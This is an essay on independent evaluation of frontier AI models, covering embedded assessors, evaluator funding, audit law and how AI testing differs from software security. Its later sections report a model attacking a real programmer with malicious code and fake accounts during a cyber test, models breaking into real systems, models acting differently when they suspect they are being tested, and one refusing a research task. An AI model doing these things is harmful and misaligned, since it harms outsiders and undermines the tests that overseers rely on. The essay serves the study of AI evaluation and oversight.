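Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing. OpenAI's assessors also have editorial control over what they publish, but OpenAI sees reports in advance and can ask for delays. The accounts of Anthropic's terms mention no similar right to ask for delays. The companies had wanted more control than this. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026) that both had sought significant power over what evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Another source said this is hard to settle because what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

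OpenAI may not remove something from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable, but an unusual rule limits what Apollo can publish from conversations. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Those results will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public, even though these are the models that outsiders most need embedded access to examine.

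METR's recent reports show that an evaluator can publicly disagree with the company whose models it evaluates. On 20 October it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic could still veto that review because METR had begun it under older terms, but it didn't. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research.

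METR's other November report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, is heavily redacted and less encouraging. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency". They protect an evaluator's reputation by letting readers see that a gap in the argument isn't the evaluator's fault, but they don't supply the missing evidence. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, whereas the terms it announced in October cover only set categories, so the report doesn't show how those terms will work.

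### Who should pay the evaluator?

Donations make METR financially independent of the companies, but are an uncertain basis for a 20-year career. In its *november 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still looking for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in the coming year. Accenture, a consulting firm that is also evaluating Anthropic's models, doesn't have this funding problem. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, which averages at least $200 million a year from each, or about 40 times what METR wanted for one line of work.

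Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither kind of funding exists yet.

Accountants have faced this conflict for much longer. In 2000 the auditor Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for selling it other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, though those companies still pay for their own audits. It also put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors and created a public board to inspect their work.

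The research on whether payment biases auditors is mixed. Mark DeFond and two colleagues reported in 2002 that auditors who earned more from consulting for a client were no less likely to warn that it might go bust. Fear of lawsuits and a ruined reputation may have kept them honest. But Clive Lennox concluded in 2000 that British companies got more favorable opinions by choosing when to change auditors. This suggests that a client's power to hire and fire its auditor may influence audits more than the size of the fee.

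The best experiment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories, published in 2013. For a randomly chosen group, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the true figure, based on rechecks, was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited polluted less.

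The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. It does support Anthropic's preference for pooled money, and suggests that someone other than the company should pick the evaluator.

### There is no agreed way to measure the risk

Rechecking worked in Gujarat because two people with the same equipment should get about the same reading from a chimney. AI evaluators have no comparably repeatable measurement for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is getting ahead of the science. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned to do well on the test. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives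 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Evaluators have made more progress on standards for their own working conditions. Transluce will describe the terms of its assessment using AEF-1, a standard from an association called the AI Evaluator Forum. A shared standard lets readers compare how freely different evaluators worked, even when they can't compare the results. A small evaluator could also cite it when a company offers worse terms.

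### METR is not a bank examiner

Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison explains the idea well but overstates the assessors' power. A bank examiner works for the government, the bank can't remove the examiner, and the regulator can order the bank to change. METR works under a contract and can only publish its findings.

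*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges objects that, besides lacking authority, METR is too small and too close to the companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also houses some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to step aside. That criticism goes too far as a judgement on METR's reports, which have contradicted Anthropic on important points. METR's size is a more serious problem. A team of six is about a sixth of its staff, so similar teams at five companies would take nearly everyone.

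Legal authority doesn't guarantee independence either. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much. Staff told Beim that examiners stationed in banks tended to defer to the banks, and one recalled seeing this happen within three weeks. Supervisors commonly move examiners between banks for this reason. Rotating AI evaluators would be difficult under another company-backed proposal Reuters describes, which would stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

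### What the law requires so far

The arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI have with evaluators could end when their contracts expire. Laws requiring outside review of models would make demand for evaluators steadier, but few exist yet.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it means for outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them; those that sign the code agree to use outside evaluators in most cases |
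| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they use outside evaluators, but needn't use any |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours; no audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large developers must have an independent audit every year |
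| Bills in Congress | Only proposed | One draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies |

The EU code currently comes closest to requiring outside evaluation, but signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A signatory can also go without outside evaluators if its model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if it has made a real effort to find qualified people, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed. Given how hard METR finds it to recruit, a company could sometimes truthfully claim the second exemption, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule that might have created jobs for them.

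SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees who deal with these risks. An embedded assessor works for a different employer, so the law probably doesn't cover them.

The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Its effect will depend on what auditors have to check. Checking whether a company followed its own published plan is much easier than judging whether the plan was good, and the two jobs would attract different people.

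In early December, the publication Transformer counted three major proposals in Washington: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to Anthropic's bank comparison, because the evaluators inside the companies would work for the government.

### A mandate could create careers or paperwork

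An employer will train junior staff for years only if it expects to have work for them. Donors can't easily guarantee that work, and a six-week pilot is certainly too short to provide it. Required annual audits can provide it, and a company that must be audited can't punish a critical auditor by abandoning audits altogether. Required penetration tests did much the same for testers in software security.

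The number of jobs might be small at first. If the Illinois law covers eight developers and each audit keeps ten people busy all year, that makes 80 jobs, equal to about 13% of the roughly 600 people who did technical AI safety research in 2025. That would be a meaningful increase for a small field, though too few jobs to form a new industry.

The case against a mandate is that companies will buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the law, as many shops did with security scans under the payment card rules. Financial audits can be poor even when a dedicated body inspects them. The American board that Congress created after Enron found that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board chooses some audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

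Guaranteed demand doesn't make a profession prestigious either. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that more than 300,000 American accountants and auditors had left their jobs in two years, a 17% decline, even though the law still required their work.

AI companies could also gain too much influence over the audits. Only a few organisations understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of their staff have friends at AI companies or could earn far more there. If developers also help write the standards, they may favour tests they already pass. Large consulting firms could then win most of the contracts because they can afford the paperwork, while small groups that ask harder questions struggle to qualify. These problems are reasons to design a mandate carefully. Voluntary access has the same conflicts of interest, and the company can also withdraw it.

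### Which terms would attract strong researchers?

Access is probably the biggest attraction, because researchers otherwise have to join a developer to study unreleased models and their training. Bug hunters ranked learning just behind money among the benefits of their work, and an embedded assessor can learn things that outsiders can't. But Anthropic isolates the METR team from the rest of METR to prevent leaks, so its members can't discuss much of what they learn with their colleagues.

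The right to publish under one's own name should matter too, because someone who spends a year on work that the company then redacts has less to show the next employer. METR's October review credits three authors, which is better than the secrecy of Anthropic's biology bounty.

Some terms that protect independence make the job less attractive. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess, which is sensible but rules out the main way people at AI companies get rich. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which can restrict where an assessor works next. A young researcher might accept either condition for a permanent, well-paid post, but would have less reason to for a four-month pilot.

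There is little direct evidence about any of this. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions for its assessors unacceptable, which is a bad sign because evaluators would want to hire people like them. But people who have left a company may judge it more harshly than others would. A better test would ask researchers to choose between pairs of hypothetical job offers that differ in pay, access, length of contract, publication rights and cooling-off period. Their choices would show how much salary each term is worth to them, including how much extra they would want in return for letting the company redact the evidence.

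## Where does the comparison between software security and AI fail?

Even an assessor with a permanent contract and generous access faces problems that testers of ordinary software mostly don't. Some only require a modified bounty or a different kind of catalogue for AI. Others undermine audits and disclosure deadlines, which worked reasonably well for software.

### People disagree about what counts as a flaw

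React2Shell was obviously a flaw, because nobody who runs a website wants strangers running code on the server. People agree much less about what an AI system should do. Suppose a nurse asks two chatbots for the lethal dose of a medicine, and only one answers. She reports the one that refused for being useless in an emergency, while a suicide-prevention charity reports the one that answered for being dangerous. Both chatbots may be behaving exactly as their developers wanted.

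Piao and colleagues compare AI to spell-checkers, which correct the grammar of abusive messages as readily as any other text. Nobody could report that as a bug, so AI may differ mainly in how much harm people expect its maker to prevent. Vendors in their study who explained why they excluded AI flaws most often said that a report showed no real impact (eight cases) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven).

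Bounties and identifiers both depend on someone deciding whether a report is valid, so these disputes make them slower and less predictable. Longpre and Appel propose that finders name the policy that the behaviour violates. This helps when a developer has a clear policy, but if a developer has few rules, few flaws will count as violations. OpenAI accounted for 26% of the company mentions in the misinformation incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, while its bounty policy put such problems "strictly out of scope".

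People also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability in software. Curl's developers and MITRE never agreed on whether a trivial overflow was one, so MITRE marked the record as disputed. In AI, people usually disagree least about the most dangerous behaviour, since hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help a stranger make a nerve agent. Disagreement is therefore worst over reports of offensive, biased or misleading answers.

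### Retraining may only make a fault rarer

React's developers fixed their flaw by changing a few pieces of code, but no line of code contains a language model's fault. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that its developer adjusts through training, so the developer has to train it further or put a filter around it. More training may only make the fault rarer, or stop it only for the wordings that testers tried. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that such flaws "cannot be fixed directly" and Google's that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

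In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two faults in the models: they reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in published documents about earlier models. A software company that published a vulnerability and then shipped it again would look negligent, but Anthropic apparently had no reliable way to remove these faults.

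A catalogue like CVE is less useful for flaws that can be made rarer but not fully fixed. A CVE record lists the affected versions of a program, so an administrator can avoid the flaw by installing a later one. A record for an AI model might only show that a fault fell from 9% of answers to 0.5% on a particular test. People who run bounty programs have to decide whether a reworded jailbreak is new or a duplicate. Disclosure deadlines are probably affected most. Publishing a software flaw after 90 days is fairly safe if users have installed the fix, but if no complete fix will ever exist, publication helps attackers whenever it happens.

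Partial repair is unusual in software but may be the normal case for AI. Still, software does have some design flaws without a clean fix. In January 2018 researchers published Spectre, a family of flaws in the way processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. Manufacturers couldn't replace every processor, so they and the makers of operating systems released partial fixes, some of which slowed computers down. Researchers kept finding new variants for years, but Spectre still got CVE identifiers and its finders got credit. A catalogue of AI flaws could likewise list a fault as reduced, and a bounty could pay for whatever reduced it.

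### A clean record in 300 tests still allows thousands of failures

If a fault appears only some of the time, a tester can easily miss it. Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times, the runs are independent, and the model never misbehaves. To find out how high the failure rate could still be, the tester works out which rate *p* would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

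The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. That still allows up to about 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

Real tests often provide weaker evidence than this because their runs aren't independent. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, gave eight models simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack people outside the exercise. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 300 runs, but these were 100 scenarios repeated three times each. If repeating a scenario always gave the same result, the 300 runs would count as only 100, and the limit on the failure rate would be about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million. But each exercise began after earlier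 attempts to solve it had failed, which makes an improper shortcut more likely. Few ordinary uses are like that, so the failure rate in everyday use should be much lower.

A company can check whether it has installed a particular software fix, although a clean test doesn't prove that the software is safe. An auditor of an AI model can often give only an upper limit on its failure rate, and only for situations like the ones tested. This makes it harder to award a certificate or prize for AI safety.

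Because AI models fail often, people who build protections can also run the same tests with and without a safeguard and show that failures fell from, say, 60% to 1%. This is rarely possible in software security. The tests might take days, whereas comparing break-ins among a company's customers could take a year. The test result is convincing only if the model behaves in tests as it does in real use.

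### The model may notice the test

On 28 July 2026, security staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) detected unusual data transfers during a routine test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The Institute had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Mythos 5 instead submitted malicious code to a real programmer's project and created fake accounts to pressure the programmer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs.

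In October the Institute published a replay of the incident. Its researchers took the progress summary that Mythos 5 had been working from just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 facts indicating that the programmer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model continue while another program simulated the internet's responses. Even with all 16 facts, Mythos 5 kept pursuing the attack in all 25 runs, although it usually answered, when asked separately, that this would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three runs in 25.

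Newer Claude models did much better. In the 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models were also far more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about the explanation.

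The same doubt applies to more reassuring results. UK AISI tested whether two earlier Claude models would sabotage safety research. Neither did so spontaneously, but AISI couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they had noticed they were being tested.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, and in 89% it wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it concluded that nobody could get hurt. But models also mistake real people for part of a simulation. During the July test, a Mythos 5 agent wrote that "GitHub is genuinely real" but still treated the programmers there as part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even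 when the model says it is in a simulation.

So a good test result has become harder to trust, though a bad one is still informative. This again favours people who find faults over people who try to show that a system is safe. It also weakens audits that rely on testing a finished model.

Ordinary products can also behave differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers had drawn attention to the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. Auditors could similarly require that AI models be monitored in real use. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the cheating code, so investigators could look for it. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, and in that case there is no comparable code to find.

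### A few companies decide who can look

Outsiders need a developer's permission to test its most capable models, and the developer can set tight limits. METR had 10 working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary METR drafted (METR, 2026).

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured versions of Mythos 5 that reasoned towards whatever conclusion let them finish a task. Their evidence is indirect because even at a government institute they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model, and a more skilled outsider would have lacked it too.

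This weakens the method that first gave hackers influence, which was to publish proof that a vendor couldn't suppress. It also limits what legal protection can achieve, because a safe harbour protects researchers who test a system but doesn't give them access to it.

Security researchers have dealt with some of this before, since websites also run on their owners' machines and companies such as Google and Facebook invited people to test them. Researchers can also download and study "open-weight" models without needing permission, because the developers release the numbers that determine the models' behaviour. A jailbreak that works on an open model may work on a closed one too. Open models are less useful for finding out what happened during one company's training, because only that company has the records.

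### A good test can help to build a stronger model

Repairing a software vulnerability makes it useless to attackers, but a good measure of an AI ability stays useful to people who want to increase that ability. For example, METR used five tasks to test Opus 5.5's ability to do AI research, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a popular competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR tests for this ability because rapid automated research could be dangerous, but a developer may want the ability and could use the same test to decide which version of a model to keep improving.

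This complicates public credit and prizes. If evaluators become famous when everyone adopts their tests, the most famous ones may also be helping developers the most. Some evaluators keep their tests private. Hasan Baig and two colleagues, who built a test of whether models can judge safety research, share it only with AI safety researchers who ask. But secrecy makes the work harder for others to check and admire.

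The risk that a test will help developers make AI models more capable is probably modest for most tests. Developers have their own ways of measuring ability, so an outside test adds little to what they know, but it may be the only evidence the public gets. Tests of whether a model deceives people or attacks strangers are also less useful for making it more capable. Security researchers have long accepted similar risks with tools such as the password cracker L0phtCrack.

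### Waiting for a catastrophe would cost too much

Software security improved largely in response to failures. Microsoft changed its priorities after worms spread through its products, and technology companies paid for OpenSSL's maintenance after Heartbleed. These failures were expensive, but people could replace passwords and payment cards afterwards. Many AI safety researchers worry about disasters that would leave no chance to recover, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that people can no longer control. Breach notification would come too late to prevent such a disaster, and no court could collect adequate damages if it were large enough.

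Near misses can replace some of these lessons. After the July incident, the Institute stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic also searched its own records, according to An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents (2026). It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

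Those incidents prompted a lot of defensive work, though they did far less damage than the worms had. But the January case went unnoticed for about seven months, so people can learn from near misses only if somebody is looking for them. A law could require companies to look, and to report what they find even when nobody gets hurt. Even then, a near miss may not frighten managers or legislators as much as a real disaster would.

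### AI may take over the evaluator's work

Anthropic used an automatic scan to flag 9.2 million of the transcripts and had Claude review them. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. UK AISI used Claude Opus 5 to run its simulated scenarios and classify the results, including the results for Opus 5 itself. If AI can also design the tests, there may be less reason to attract people into evaluation.

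The best evidence on this comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well models choose experiments. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent, the same one every time, wrote the code, so the tested model's coding skill didn't affect the result. The eight tasks were all in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip.

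They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits and without AI help in choosing experiments. They compared the model with the best human attempt at each task. If that expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. On average, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

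The result is impressive, but it covers only part of an evaluator's job:

- Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the research problem, so the test doesn't show whether a model can choose one worth solving.
- They deliberately picked tasks with quick feedback and scores that are easy to check. The most serious risks have no such score.
- The 2.3 measures how fast a model reaches a given score. The quality of models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.
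- Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, so its result comes from seven.

Models seem weaker at judging which research to pursue, which TasteVal leaves out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Human researchers agreed with the preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, give or take about 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. The test predates Opus 5.5, so the gap may have narrowed. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

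AI is likely to take over running tests and sorting results before it takes over deciding what to test. That mostly threatens mechanisms that take years to produce results, such as fellowships and the junior jobs that mandatory audits might create. Employers still want more security analysts after decades of automatic scanners, but scanners never improved as fast as AI is improving now. Doubling every three months means a 16-fold increase in a year, and a fellow who spends that year learning to run experiments may find that employers no longer need the skill.

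Keeping people involved also makes sense even if models become better at the work, because a model that evaluates other models from the same company may share their blind spots. Having an independent fund pay for the evaluation wouldn't change that.

### Which differences matter most?

The ranking below puts first the differences that would most change which mechanisms to choose.

| Rank | Difference | Effect on the choice of mechanism |
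|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few companies control access | Bounties, public credit and safe harbours achieve little for unreleased models unless a contract or law also guarantees access |
| 2 | Models may notice tests | Audits need to cover training records and real use, as well as tests of the finished model |
| 3 | Some disasters would be too large to learn from | Rules that apply before release, and reports of near misses, matter more than liability |
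| 4 | AI may do the evaluator's work | Money is safer in training people to choose questions and check results than to run tests |
| 5 | Repair is partial and failures are a matter of frequency | Bounties and catalogues can still work if they record rates, but fixed publication deadlines need exceptions |
| 6 | People dispute what counts as a flaw | Some reports need an independent judge |
| 7 | Tests can help developers build stronger models | Evaluators should keep some tests private |

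Access matters more than test awareness, partly because researchers need access to detect test awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues could count how often models' reasoning mentioned a possible test because they could read that reasoning in full. Companies often show outsiders only a summary.

The fourth place where the comparison fails is the least certain. If models stay poor at choosing questions, automation will mainly make evaluators more productive. If they become good at that too, automation will matter more than anything else in the table, because the main problem will be how people can check work they no longer do, rather than how to attract people to it.
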